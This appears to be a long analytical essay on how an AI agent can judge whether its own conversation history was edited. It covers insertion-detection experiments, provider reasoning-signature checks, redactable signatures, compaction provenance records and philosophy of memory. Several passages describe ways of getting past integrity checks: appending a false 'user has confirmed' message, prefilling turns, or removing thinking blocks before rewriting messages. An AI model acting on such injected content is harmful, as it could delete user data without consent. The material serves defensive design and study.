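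Models rarely point out edited turns unprompted. In a further test, 14 models read the same conversations, some with one assistant turn replaced. Opus 4.6 was the best at telling replaced turns from original ones when asked. Given one of each, it would rate the replaced turn as more suspicious about 80% of the time. The tested models had not written the original turns either, so the test measures whether they can tell if a turn fits its conversation more than whether they recognize their own work. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue the conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned a replaced turn, and mentions were rare.

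### Evidence from inside the model

A model's answers about authorship may not reflect everything that its internal processing registers. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a sign that doesn't depend on asking. They measured entropy, which describes how unsure a model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the model's probability for token $v$. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and rises as the probabilities spread out.

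Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. Overall, they report that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been further trained as an assistant.

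A model can also react to a change of plan. A chat model asked to think of a food and describe it usually chooses one before it writes its first word. When the researchers began the reply with "Haggis is", the model's entropy stayed higher for the rest of the answer than when the question asked for haggis. The same happened with seven other subjects, such as sports and philosophers.

One of the models, Llama-3.1-70B, could also report prefills when asked. To find out how, the researchers altered what the model had stored internally while reading the question. When they replaced its representation of the open question about food with that of the question about haggis, the prefilled haggis opening matched the stored plan, and the model stopped reporting a prefill. Conversely, when Llama had freely chosen a food and the researchers swapped in the haggis question, it reported a prefill that had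 never happened.

The model's verdict stayed the same when the researchers applied only the part of the change related to surprise and entropy, so the signal that affects entropy played no part in these reports. A model may therefore react to foreign text through one mechanism and report it through another, which would fit the weak link between resistance and detection in the preference test. But the two papers studied different models, and Asvin G. and Lindsey used older open models with simple prompts. They didn't test agents, whose messages alternate with large amounts of tool output.

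In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found something similar in Claude. He showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident.

He then repeated the test, but added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity as it read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as intentional much more often, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, so interference alone doesn't explain it. Adding the bread concept after the forced word didn't work either. The model therefore seems to check whether a word matches what it was previously inclined to say, not just whether it suits the sentence.

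Both experiments suggest that "I didn't write this" means something closer to "this isn't what I would have written here". If so, changing the earlier context could make an agent's own words seem foreign. Suppose the mailbox agent read a message from the accountant and wrote, "I'll leave the ones from Harlow & Co. in the inbox." If the program later clears the accountant's message to save space, nothing in the history explains the remark, and it may look as though someone inserted it. This prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, since the experiments changed internal activity and not the text.

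### When a message doesn't sound like the agent

An agent that notices nothing odd in its history has little evidence that the history is unedited. In the preference test, Opus 4.5 missed between 65% and 91% of the insertions that opposed its preference, even when asked about tampering. If it initially thought there was a 50% chance that someone had inserted a particular answer, noticing nothing would lower that estimate only to between 39% and 48%. If the writer had imitated its style, the estimate would stay close to 50%.

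A feeling that a message is foreign can be stronger evidence, but only under favorable conditions. In the preference test, Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms, so a "not me" there was almost certainly right. In the coding sessions, Opus 4.6 also said "not me" about most of its own successful work. An agent in the middle of a task usually can't tell which of these situations is closer to its own.

An agent's genuine messages can also sound unlike it, perhaps because it wrote them under a different system prompt or while compacting its history with instructions to be brief. An inserted message can sound just like the agent if an earlier version of the same model wrote it or the developer copied the agent's phrasing.

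The agent can often check whether a message is accurate without knowing who wrote it. If its last reply begins "Since you have confirmed, I will now delete", it should look for the confirmation in the user's messages. If the user did confirm, the sentence is accurate even if a developer wrote it. Without a confirmation, the sentence doesn't give the agent permission to delete anything, even if the agent wrote it. If compaction has removed the user's messages, the agent can still ask the user.

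## What a signature shows when editing is allowed

An agent can't reliably tell from a message's style whether it wrote the message, but cryptography can answer the narrower question of whether a text has changed since a particular party issued it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to check that the hidden reasoning developers send back to a model still fits the conversation around it. These checks reject many legitimate edits along with harmful ones. Less familiar kinds of signature allow only certain changes.

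### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature is a short value computed from a text with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed. An authentication tag works similarly, but the same secret key makes and checks it, so outsiders can't check it. In both cases, a successful check shows that someone who held the secret key issued exactly this text. It doesn't show that the reader wrote the text, that the text is true, or that it belongs at this point in the conversation.

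Suppose the agent asks the mailbox user on Monday about deleting 12 old drafts. She replies "Yes, delete them", and her mail app signs the message. On Friday a program places the same message after a question about deleting 1,900 newsletters. The signature is still valid, because she wrote those words and nobody has altered them.

Providers' reasoning blocks used to have this weakness. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes a cryptographer's experiments from before the new checks, in which both companies' servers rejected altered blocks but accepted intact ones in other conversations, and even in other accounts. He also found no public-key signature in the field Anthropic calls a signature. The field seems to contain encrypted data with an authentication tag. If so, a user or auditor can't verify a saved transcript without Anthropic's help.

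### How Anthropic ties reasoning to a history

Recent Claude models reason before they answer, and the interface returns this reasoning in thinking blocks. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block's signature field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's program sends the block back with the next request, and the server decrypts the reasoning for the model. Any readable text in the block is a summary that a different model wrote. Recent models omit this text by default, and the server ignores anything a developer puts in its place.

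Anthropic's 2025 guide *Extended thinking* explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that year, saw reasoning only from the latest turn or tool session. Newer models keep reasoning from all earlier turns, so a reasoning block can now influence an agent hours later, when the history around it may have changed.

Anthropic's check, which it calls preserved thinking, applied first to accounts created from August 31, 2026. It ties each thinking block to its prefix, meaning the system prompt, the set of tools and every earlier message. Other thinking blocks aren't part of the prefix, but each block records the one before it. A simplified formula for the tag on block $i$ is

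$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_k\big(r_i,\ h(p_i),\ t_{i-1}\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{MAC}_k$ computes an authentication tag with Anthropic's secret key $k$, $r_i$ is the reasoning, $p_i$ is the prefix, and $t_{i-1}$ is the previous block's tag. The hash function $h$ turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint that no other text is likely to share. Anthropic tells developers to treat the field as opaque, so the formula only models how the check behaves.

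If a developer edits the third message in a history, the prefix changes for every later block, and all of those blocks fail. Blocks before the third message are unaffected. These are some of the cases Anthropic lists:

| Change between two requests | Later thinking blocks |
|---|---|
| Adding messages at the end | Valid |
| Removing every thinking block before some point | Valid |
| Compaction or clearing by Anthropic's server | Valid |
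| Changing the limit on reply length | Valid |
| Editing, reordering or deleting an earlier message | Invalid |
| Changing the system prompt or editing a tool | Invalid |
| Removing a thinking block from the middle | Invalid |
| Linking to an image whose content has changed | Invalid |

Developers can choose how the server handles an invalid block. With "error", the default, the server rejects the request and names the first block that failed. With "drop_block", the server removes that block and every thinking block after it, and the model answers without them. The reply lists the dropped blocks and the reason for each, such as a changed prefix or a switch to a model that can't read them.

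That list goes to the developer's program, and Anthropic describes no similar notice to the model. If the mailbox agent had decided an hour earlier that "clear out" meant preparing a list for approval, it could lose that reasoning and see no sign that the reasoning had existed.

As of late 2026, whether the check applies depends on the model and the age of the account. It has applied to everyone using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since those models launched on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, an article for customers, also lists Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but only for accounts created since August 31. Developers with older accounts can turn on the check themselves. Some of these models also tie reasoning to the account that produced it. If an unrelated account sends that reasoning, the server drops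 it without an error.

Anthropic's stated reason for the check is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A customer could sometimes get Claude to print its encrypted reasoning by editing the text before a thinking block. The check therefore protects Anthropic from its customers. It does little to protect a user's instructions from an operator or an error-prone compactor, and Anthropic doesn't present it as a way to do so.

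### The same summary, with and without an error

Anthropic's own compaction removes or replaces old messages, but later thinking can stay valid because the check compares what the developer sent, before the server changes it. With on-demand compaction, recent turns can keep their thinking if the developer meets certain conditions.

If a developer summarizes the old turns in their own software and keeps the recent ones, the thinking in the recent turns fails the check, even if the model reads exactly the same summary and turns. Anthropic warns that this also happens with its threshold compaction if the developer puts recent turns back after the summary. The developer then has to remove the thinking from those turns or let the server drop it.

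Developers can avoid the problem by replacing the entire history with a summary and the next instruction, which leaves no old thinking whose signature could fail the check. Anthropic recommends this approach and reports that, for most workloads, it performs about as well as more elaborate ones.

Suppose a developer's compactor drops the user's instruction "do not delete anything until I confirm" from its summary. The server returns an error if the program keeps the last ten turns with their thinking along with the summary, but accepts the request if the program keeps only the summary. The user's rule is lost in both cases. The error is unrelated to that loss, because it would have appeared even if the summary had quoted her exactly.

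A valid block also doesn't show that the model now sees what it saw when it produced the reasoning. If the server clears the text of 300 emails, the agent's reasoning about them still passes the signature check. Anthropic offers reminders that apply for only one turn. The developer has to leave an expired reminder in the history for the check to succeed, although the model no longer sees it.

### Changes the check can't detect

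Ordinary assistant text isn't signed. The server can detect a change to it only if a later thinking block has that text in its prefix. A developer who removes all the thinking blocks can rewrite every assistant message without causing an error. Removing them isn't suspicious in itself, since Anthropic suggests it as one way to repair a failed request.

The check also can't detect a false message that was already in the history when the model reasoned. For example, an operator's program might add an assistant message reading "The user has confirmed the deletion" and then request the next reply. Adding messages at the end is allowed, so the model's next thinking block is tied to a history that contains the false statement. If the operator later deletes the message to correct the mistake, the deletion causes an error.

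The operator can instead correct the statement by adding a system message at the end. Anthropic recommends doing this whenever instructions change during a session, for example to say that a workspace is now read-only. The history then contains the old statement followed by its correction, so the agent can see that something changed. Operators could restore a lost user rule in the same way without invalidating any reasoning.

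### OpenAI's encrypted items

OpenAI's models also return their reasoning in encrypted form. As of June 2026, the company's guide *Reasoning models* advised developers who shorten a history to leave everything since the last user message unchanged, so that the model has the context it needs. The guide didn't describe a check on earlier messages.

Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI removes reasoning if someone has inserted or edited content before it. The request still succeeds, and the response lists what the server removed and why. The server also removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another organization or a less capable model, or when the developer's identifier for the end user changes. Like Anthropic, OpenAI describes these removals as a safeguard against distillation.

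OpenAI's check is more lenient about deletion. Removing whole items from the history doesn't by itself trigger it, presumably because many programs shorten histories by dropping old messages. An operator could delete the user's message that sets the rule and the model would keep all its later reasoning, whereas if the operator reworded the rule, the server would remove that reasoning. The table compares the two checks where they apply.

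| What the operator does | Anthropic | OpenAI, from GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the user's rule | Error, or later reasoning dropped | Later reasoning removed |
| Deletes the message with the rule | Error, or later reasoning dropped | Later reasoning kept |
| Adds a false confirmation at the end | Reasoning kept | Reasoning kept |
| Removes all reasoning, then edits messages | Nothing left to check | Nothing left to check |

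OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* warns that losing the reasoning can make answers worse and may cause the model to use tokens repeating earlier work. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep the prefix unchanged when they change settings. In *Conversation state*, it also asks them to preserve the history that produced any reasoning they send back.

The encrypted item that OpenAI's compaction returns also limits tampering. Developers can't read the summary inside it, so they can't reword a particular sentence, and OpenAI asks them to pass the compacted history on unchanged. However, encryption alone doesn't always reveal changes to a text, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it checks these items. The summary may also leave out the user's rule even if nobody has altered the item.

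### Signatures made for permitted edits

Adding a correction at the end doesn't help an operator who needs to remove something, such as a card number a customer pasted into a chat. Blanking out the digits changes an earlier message, so later reasoning fails both providers' checks. Cryptographers worked on a similar problem in the early 2000s, for documents such as medical records that someone must partly black out before sharing.

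Johnson, Molnar and colleagues (2002), in *Homomorphic Signature Schemes*, introduced redactable signatures. The basic idea is to split a text into parts $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and compute a separate fingerprint for each one, using a random value $s_i$:

$$c_i = h(m_i, s_i), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(c_1, \dots, c_n)$$

To remove part 3, an editor deletes the text $m_3$ and its random value $s_3$ but passes on the fingerprint $c_3$. A reader computes the other fingerprints from the remaining text and random values, adds $c_3$ to the list and checks the signature $\sigma$, which is still valid. If fingerprints were computed without random values, a reader could hash "yes" and "no" and compare the results with $c_3$ to learn which one had been deleted.

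Their construction arranges the fingerprints in a tree. Each fingerprint higher up covers the two below it, and the signer signs only the top one. If 1,024 neighboring emails fill one branch of the tree, an editor can replace them all with a single fingerprint.

*Sanitizable Signatures* (Ateniese, Chou and colleagues, 2005) describes a scheme that lets an editor replace text as well as remove it. The signer marks which parts may be changed and names the editor. Readers usually can't tell whether the editor has changed those parts, but in a dispute the signer can prove that the editor did by producing the original. Brzuska, Pöhls and Samelin (2012) designed a version in which any reader can tell whether the signer or the editor produced the current text.

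| Scheme | Who may edit | What they may do | Is the edit visible? | Who can prove who made it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redactable (2002) | Anyone who has the signed text | Remove parts | Yes, as gaps | Nobody |
| Sanitizable (2005) | The editor the signer names | Replace the marked parts | Usually not | The signer |
| Sanitizable with public accountability (2012) | The editor the signer names | Replace the marked parts | Yes | Any reader |

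A visible edit is usually better for an agent, because the agent then knows it is reading replacement text. Even the 2002 scheme would improve on an ordinary summary. Anyone could remove the user's rule, but the agent could see from the gap that a message was missing and ask her about it.

### The mailbox history with the rule locked

Suppose the user's mail app also runs the agent's mail tool and has its own signing key. The app signs the history as a sanitizable document with four parts and names the operator's compaction program as the editor.

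| Part | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $m_0$ | The session number, the number of parts, and which of them are editable | Locked |
| $m_1$ | The user's request, including "Do not delete anything until I confirm" | Locked |
| $m_2$ | The agent's reply, "I'll check with you before deleting anything" | Locked |
| $m_3$ | The text of the 300 emails the agent has opened | Editable |

The app uses an ordinary hash for the locked parts. For $m_3$ it uses a chameleon hash, which lets the holder of a secret number $x$ swap in another text without changing the fingerprint. One simple version is

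$$CH(m, s) = g^{m}\, y^{s} \bmod p, \qquad y = g^{x} \bmod p$$

where $g$, $y$ and $p$ are public numbers, $m$ is the text written as a number, and $s$ is random. When the editor replaces $m$ with $m'$, it keeps the fingerprint the same by choosing

$$s' = s + \frac{m - m'}{x} \pmod q$$

where $q$ is the number of multiplications by $g$ after which the results repeat.

Numbers small enough to check by hand offer no security but show how this works. Take $p = 23$, $q = 11$, $g = 2$ and $x = 3$, so $y = 8$. If the number 5 stands for the emails and $s = 4$, the fingerprint is $2^5 \times 8^4 \bmod 23 = 18$. The compactor now wants to replace the emails with a summary, represented by 9. The formula gives $s' = 10$, and $2^9 \times 8^{10} \bmod 23$ is again 18. The mail app's signature covers only the fingerprint, so it stays valid. (Anyone who sees both versions can work out $x$ from this simple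 hash, so a practical scheme needs one without that weakness.)

After compaction, the history contains the user's request and the agent's promise word for word, followed by a short note that the agent has opened 300 emails and filed 84 receipts. If the compactor had left out the rule, or narrowed it to "anything from this year", the signature would not match.

The compactor could still write "The user confirmed the deletion at 2:10" in the editable part, and the signature would be valid. The program that prepares the model's input has to label that part as the editor's text so that the agent doesn't read it as the user's words. The signature also doesn't cover later messages. If the user adds a rule in the afternoon, the app has to sign that message too and link it to the earlier history. Otherwise, someone could leave the message out and the remaining signatures would still be valid.

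A language model can't reliably verify a signature by reading it, so the agent also depends on a program that does the arithmetic and puts the result in its context. In most products the operator controls that program. The scheme would let the user prove afterwards that someone had changed her rule, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest operator from showing the agent a false result.

### Recent proposals for agents

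Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes using redactable or sanitizable signatures, but two papers from 2026 propose checks for language models that allow for some ordinary changes or record where a text came from.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) proposes linking each user turn and reasoning block only to its session and to the item immediately before it. Tying every block to the complete earlier transcript would break three things that users legitimately do, which are branching a conversation, compacting old turns and switching to a cheaper model. Under the proposal, recent turns would still be linked to one another after compaction, so their reasoning could remain usable. The links would verify the original order of those turns but not the quality of the summary before them.

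The paper acknowledges that these links don't stop someone from replaying a whole conversation in order, so it adds a rule that the server should never accept the same block twice. The provider must then remember something about past blocks, and the paper suggests keeping only the top fingerprint of a tree like the one used for redactable signatures.

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signed prompts that carry a record of their origins, along with a context that chains each entry to earlier ones. To prevent reuse, a signature also covers an identifier for the context, and the system checks a sequence number and the time. This would solve the problem with "Yes, delete them", because Monday's message would carry Monday's sequence number and fail the check on Friday.

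The paper claims that an attacker would have to break the cryptography, not just use clever wording. That is plausible for altered or reused messages, but a compactor with permission to write a summary can leave out a rule without breaking any cryptography. The paper leaves checking meaning to future work, which might involve having several models compare their judgments.

### A provenance record for a summary

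A summary is new text, so a signature on the original messages can't cover it. A compactor can instead attach a provenance record, which describes where the summary came from, and sign the two together. For the mailbox, the record might contain the following.

| Field | Example | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The compactor's model and the version of its prompt | Testing how often that combination drops rules |
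| Source | Messages 1 to 640 of session 17 | Finding the messages the summary replaced |
| Hash of the original | A fingerprint of those 640 messages | Confirming that a stored copy is complete and unaltered |
| Hash of the summary | A fingerprint of the new text | Detecting later edits |
| Time | June 3, 2:05 p.m. | Identifying messages too recent for the summary to cover |
| Authority | The operator's setting, "may summarize tool results, must quote the user" | Comparing the edit with what the editor was allowed to do |

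PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, gives software a standard vocabulary for this kind of record. It has terms for deriving one text from another, attributing a text to someone, and acting on another party's behalf.

The signature shows who made these claims. A faulty compactor could sign a record that lists 640 messages when it had read only the last 200. The hash of the original wouldn't reveal the error, because a program can compute the hash without giving the model all the text.

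The record can't show that the summary is faithful. Suppose the compactor writes one summary that includes the user's rule and another that omits it. Their records could list the same author, source, time and authority and differ only in the hash of the summary, and both signatures would be valid.

A program can check a summary's exact quotations against the source. If the summary contains "Do not delete anything until I confirm" with a reference to message 1, the program can look up that message and compare the words. This catches misquotations and invented quotations, but it catches omissions only if the program has a list of sentences that must appear, such as the pinned rules in Chen's experiments. Otherwise, a person or another model has to read the source and judge what mattered, and the model that judged the ProgramBench summaries sometimes got this wrong.

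All of these comparisons require the original. A hash can confirm that a saved transcript is the right one, but it can't restore a lost sentence. After a second compaction, the source field would read something like "summary 1 and messages 641 to 1,200", and a checker would have to follow the first summary's record back to the first 640 messages. An operator who can't store everything should keep those earliest messages, because users often state their rules there.

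## Memory, diary or testimony

A provenance record can identify who wrote a summary, but the agent still has to decide how to treat its contents. People usually rely on their memories without checking them, on a diary because they wrote it themselves, and on other people's reports as far as they trust those people. An agent's history resembles memory because it is the agent's only access to its past, a diary because it is a written text, and a report because someone else may have written parts of it. Philosophers disagree about what each kind of record gives the person relying on it, and so about how much an agent can accept from its history without checking.

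Suppose the mailbox agent searches for newsletters by sender. It finds 1,900 messages from addresses that look like mailing lists, and it opens none of them. Its history might later contain any of these passages:

- A faithful summary: the compactor writes, "A search by sender found 1,900 messages from mailing lists. I haven't opened any."
- A prefilled turn: the program starts the agent's next reply with "I have read all 1,900 messages and none of them is personal."
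- A silently edited turn: the agent wrote, "I checked the senders of all 1,900 messages," and someone deleted "the senders of".

### Preserving earlier reasons

*Content Preservation* (Burge, 1993) starts from a problem in Descartes. Someone who works through a long proof can't hold every step in mind at the end, so she knows that the last step follows from the first only because she remembers going through the steps in between. Descartes accepted that long deductions are more open to error than truths a person grasps all at once.

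Burge thinks a mathematician's memory keeps step 12 of her proof available for further use, and the justification for that step is still the original proof. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) explains that, for Burge, the strength of this justification doesn't depend on how reliable the preserving process is. If her memory counted instead as an extra premise ("I remember proving step 12, and my memory is usually right, so step 12 is probably true"), every long proof in mathematics would depend partly on a claim about the mathematician.

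Philosophers call the general view preservationism. In *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, Frise (2017) defines it as the view that if a person forms a justified belief and retains it in memory, the belief is still justified later, as long as nothing counts against it. Frise describes this as an unchallenged orthodoxy and argues against it, partly with findings from cognitive psychology.

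The word "retains" doesn't easily fit a summary, because the model keeps nothing between steps and instead reads a new sentence written by the compactor. Strictly speaking, a paraphrase by another process isn't preservation by memory, even if it is accurate. But Burge thinks conversation can preserve reasons too. According to his Acceptance Principle, a person may accept something that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. In *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (1997), he bases this permission on a connection between making assertions, having reasons and stating truths.

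If Burge is right, a paraphrase can preserve justification as long as it preserves content, so the agent may rely on the faithful summary without first proving that the compactor is reliable. The agent may at first accept the prefill too, because it also appears to be presented as true. But nobody read the messages, so there is no earlier justification to preserve. The agent can also find a strong reason for doubt in its own history, which contains no tool calls that open the messages. In the last case, the search justified a claim about senders, but the edited turn contains a larger claim that nothing ever justified.

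The Acceptance Principle covers only what a text presents as true, so it doesn't help with omissions. A summary that omits the user's rule doesn't assert that she set no rules. The agent could properly accept every sentence in it and still have no basis for concluding that it may delete mail.

### A causal link to the event

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set a stricter standard in "Remembering" (1966). They hold that a person can remember an event only if she experienced it and her present knowledge exists because of that experience. Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, accepts this and repeats a case of theirs to show that not every causal chain is enough. A man tells a friend about an event he experienced and later forgets it completely. The friend then tells him what he once said. His knowledge now comes from his own experience, through the friend, but he doesn't remember the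 event.

Compaction works the same way. The agent sees the search results, the compactor summarizes the agent's transcript, and the agent later reads in the summary what it had found. By Martin and Deutscher's standard, even a perfect summary is testimony about the agent's own past.

They thought that real remembering needs a memory trace, something the experience leaves behind that later produces the recollection. According to *Representing the past*, they argued that this trace must be a structural analogue of the event. The groove in a vinyl record is a structural analogue of music, because its shape varies along its length as the sound varied over time. Deutscher's much later encyclopedia entry, *Memory* (2017), describes the view that people remember only as much of an event as they retain in this form, and imagine or infer the rest. An agent's full transcript is close to such an analogue,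 since each line of search results corresponds to one message. The summary reduces all the messages to a number and a category.

Shoemaker discusses a case that suggests a test for whether a record has a causal link to the past. Surgeons move Brown's brain into Robinson's body, and the man who wakes up, "Brownson", describes Brown's life as his own. His claims match Brown's life, but that isn't enough to show that he remembers it. Because he has Brown's brain, his claims would also have been different if Brown's life had been different, and Shoemaker takes this as a sign of a causal connection.

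The three passages have very different results on this test. If the search had found 1,700 messages, the faithful summary would have given that number. The program would have inserted the same prefill whatever the agent had done. The edited turn would still give the right number of messages, but it would describe a full check of them even if the agent had only glanced at the senders.

Developers can run a version of this test on their own software by giving the compactor two histories that differ in a single fact and checking whether the summaries differ too. If that fact were a user's rule, many compactors would probably fail because they often drop such rules, but a program that copies the rule word for word would pass.

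### Human memory also rewrites

The contrast between real memory and a summary depends on what human memory does. *Reconstructing Memory* (De Brigard, 2011) describes the received view, in which memory's function is to store past experiences and retrieve them accurately. Many psychologists now think that people partly reconstruct an event each time they recall it, filling gaps with general knowledge and other experiences.

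This is a problem for the causal theory. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, reports its critics' observation that several experiences can shape a single memory trace. If a woman has eaten at the same restaurant thirty times, one trace may contain something from every visit, so it is unclear how the trace could connect her recollection to one particular dinner. In 2016, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian went further and argued that remembering is a form of imagining the past and needs no trace of the particular event, as long as a reliable system produces it.

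If Michaelian is right, a summary isn't worse than memory just because a compactor rewrote the history. The compactor's reliability matters instead. Summaries can't all be judged alike on reliability, because retention of rules varied so much with the compactor and the kind of history. The prefill still doesn't count as memory, because the program that produced it wasn't meant to represent the past.

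Jennifer Lackey argued in 2005 that memory can sometimes create justification as well as preserve it. If the doubts that undermine a person's belief fade and the belief stays, Lackey thinks the belief can become justified although it wasn't before. Something similar happens when a summary drops a hedge such as "probably". The agent that reads the summary no longer has a reason to open a few messages before deleting any, so it might delete a personal letter without having reasoned badly. The fault would then lie with the process that removed the doubt, which is a good reason to test the compactor as well as the agent.

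### Remembering what someone else did

An assistant message usually describes an action in the first person, even when another model or a developer wrote it. Shoemaker mainly examines a similar possibility in people, asking what would follow if someone could know about another person's actions in the way she now remembers her own.

In ordinary memory, a man who accurately remembers shouting something at a rally can't be wrong only about who shouted. Shoemaker calls this immunity to error through misidentification. The man may still misremember what happened. His memories of what other people did don't have this immunity. He could remember the scene perfectly and still be wrong that John shouted, because it might have been John's twin.

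He then imagines "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that the original experience may have belonged to someone else. People with quasi-memories could recall an action "from the inside", as the person doing it, and wrongly think they had done it. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, explains that a quasi-memory of doing something still shows that somebody did it, but not whether it was the person remembering.

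An agent can apply the same distinction to messages that appear under its name:

| Message | Did anyone do it? | Did the model now reading it do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report of its search | Yes | Yes |
| The same report, inherited from another model | Yes | No |
| An inserted report of a search that an employee ran | Yes | No |
| The prefill about reading all 1,900 messages | No | No |
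| The edited turn | Only the check of the senders | Only the check of the senders |

The prefilled message doesn't even qualify as a quasi-memory, because a true quasi-memory requires that somebody had the experience. The agent can't tell from the text alone which row a message belongs to.

The middle column is enough for most decisions about the mailbox. If another model really did run the search, the current model can use the result just as if it had run the search itself. The last column matters when the user asks, "Why did you search by sender?" The model can quote any reason stated in the earlier message. If there is none, the model should say so, since a reason it comes up with now may have had nothing to do with the earlier choice.

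Even a faithful summary can misrepresent how its writer knows what happened. Shoemaker distinguishes between knowing an action from the inside and knowing it by watching someone else. A compactor that reads a finished transcript under a different prompt is more like an observer, even if the same model did the work. When it writes "I haven't opened any," it puts an observer's report into the first person. Beginning the sentence with "The transcript shows" would describe the source more accurately.

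#### Combining parts of different events

Quasi-memories can also combine events that were never connected. Shoemaker's example is a stone that rolls from the top of a hill to the middle and then to the bottom. If a person remembers both halves, the same stone rolled all the way down. If she only quasi-remembers them, two different observers may each have seen one half, with different stones on different hills. Both quasi-memories would then be accurate even though no stone rolled the whole way.

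A background process that merges notes from many sessions could do the same thing. An agent might list 1,900 newsletters in one session and carefully read 40 messages in another. The merged note could say, "Listed the newsletters and read them." Both parts come from real events, but the agent never read the 1,900 newsletters.

As a remedy, Shoemaker requires a causal chain from the original experience. Someone who could trace that chain would learn when and where each event happened. For text, a provenance record can serve the same purpose if it lists a source for each statement. A single record for the whole merged note would list both sessions and leave the mistake uncorrected.

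#### When the agent may assume that an action was its own

Even where quasi-memories are possible, Shoemaker thinks people could start by assuming that the actions they recall from the inside are their own. He imagines that blood stores memories, so that a transfusion gives the patient memories of a few of the donor's actions. The patient's own memories would still outnumber those from any one donor, so without other evidence she could think it more likely that she did an action she remembers than that any particular donor did.

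This conclusion is weaker than it may sound. If 40% of her apparent memories were her own and 20% came from each of three donors, any given memory would be more likely to be hers than any one donor's, but there would still be a 60% chance that it came from one of the donors.

The assumption suits an agent whose operator rarely inserts messages. It doesn't suit a cheaper model that takes over a long session, because nearly all the assistant messages at that point come from the previous model. Shoemaker allows for such a case, writing that if the memories from one source outnumbered the patient's own, that source would be the "main stream" and no longer a tributary. An operator can remove the uncertainty by adding a system message that marks where the switch took place.

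#### Memories that lose their context

*Further thoughts on memory* discusses Marya Schechtman's view that a memory's content depends partly on its place in a person's wider psychology, so a memory transplanted into another mind would lose some of its content. The paper replies that content depends on a person's relations to her physical and social surroundings, and argues that cases of amnesia and multiple personality make Schechtman's view less plausible.

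Whichever view is right about people, a message can lose meaning when its context changes, even if it is copied exactly. "Clear out" lost meaning this way in the mailbox summary, which omitted the user's rule.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a written record can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps a notebook in which he writes everything he learns. He looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the role in his life that memory plays in hers.

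They list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

An agent's current history has more of the first two features than Otto's notebook does, because the model processes it at every step. A memory store that the agent has to search has less of them. The third feature varies. In the experiments on disowned turns, models often accepted an inserted answer as their own but then went back to their original preference.

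The fourth feature distinguishes the three passages. The faithful summary contains the conclusion because the agent reached it, although the compactor chose the words. The agent had never accepted the claim in the prefill before it appeared there. It had accepted the statement about senders, but not the shorter sentence that the edit produced.

Clark and Chalmers call it "arguable" whether the fourth feature, past endorsement, is necessary, because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also ask whether Otto believes new information that someone else has put in his notebook, but don't give a definite answer. If past endorsement isn't necessary, a false sentence could become the agent's belief as soon as a developer inserted it.

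Clark and Chalmers are firmer about a related objection, that Otto's notebook is too easy to interfere with to count as memory. They reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain as well, and this mere possibility doesn't show that she has no beliefs. The reply is less convincing for an agent, whose operator may edit its history every day as part of normal operation. It also concerns only what the agent believes. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who mistakenly wrote 51st Street in his notebook. They say he believes the museum is on 51st Street, but that doesn't make the address correct or give him good evidence for it. An agent with a false sentence in its memory store could be in the same position.

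Clark and Chalmers's theory of the extended mind explains why it may not matter that another model writes an agent's notes. They allow that a secretary, an accountant or a partner could hold some of a person's beliefs for her, given enough trust, reliance and access. A good background agent could do the same for an agent that talks to users. Trust is the condition most in doubt, because a person learns over years whether her accountant is careful, while the agent may know nothing about the model that edited its notes.

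Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, objects that biological memory reconstructs the past and helps regulate what a person believes, which a notebook can't do. Otto's entries stay as he wrote them. Background agents that merge and revise notes make a memory store less like a notebook in this respect. But revision can also introduce more errors, as with the permission that remained after the user's leave ended, so being more like human memory isn't always an advantage.

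### The earlier self as another source

Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that a person's earlier self has no special authority over what she should believe now. He compares two cases. In one, a physicist called Fickle Frank switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without learning anything new. In the other, a dozen physicists at a conference each defend a different interpretation. Frank seems irrational and the other physicists don't. Hedden explains this by their evidence, which differs among the physicists at the conference but stays the same for Frank all day, rather than by a requirement that one person's beliefs fit together over time.

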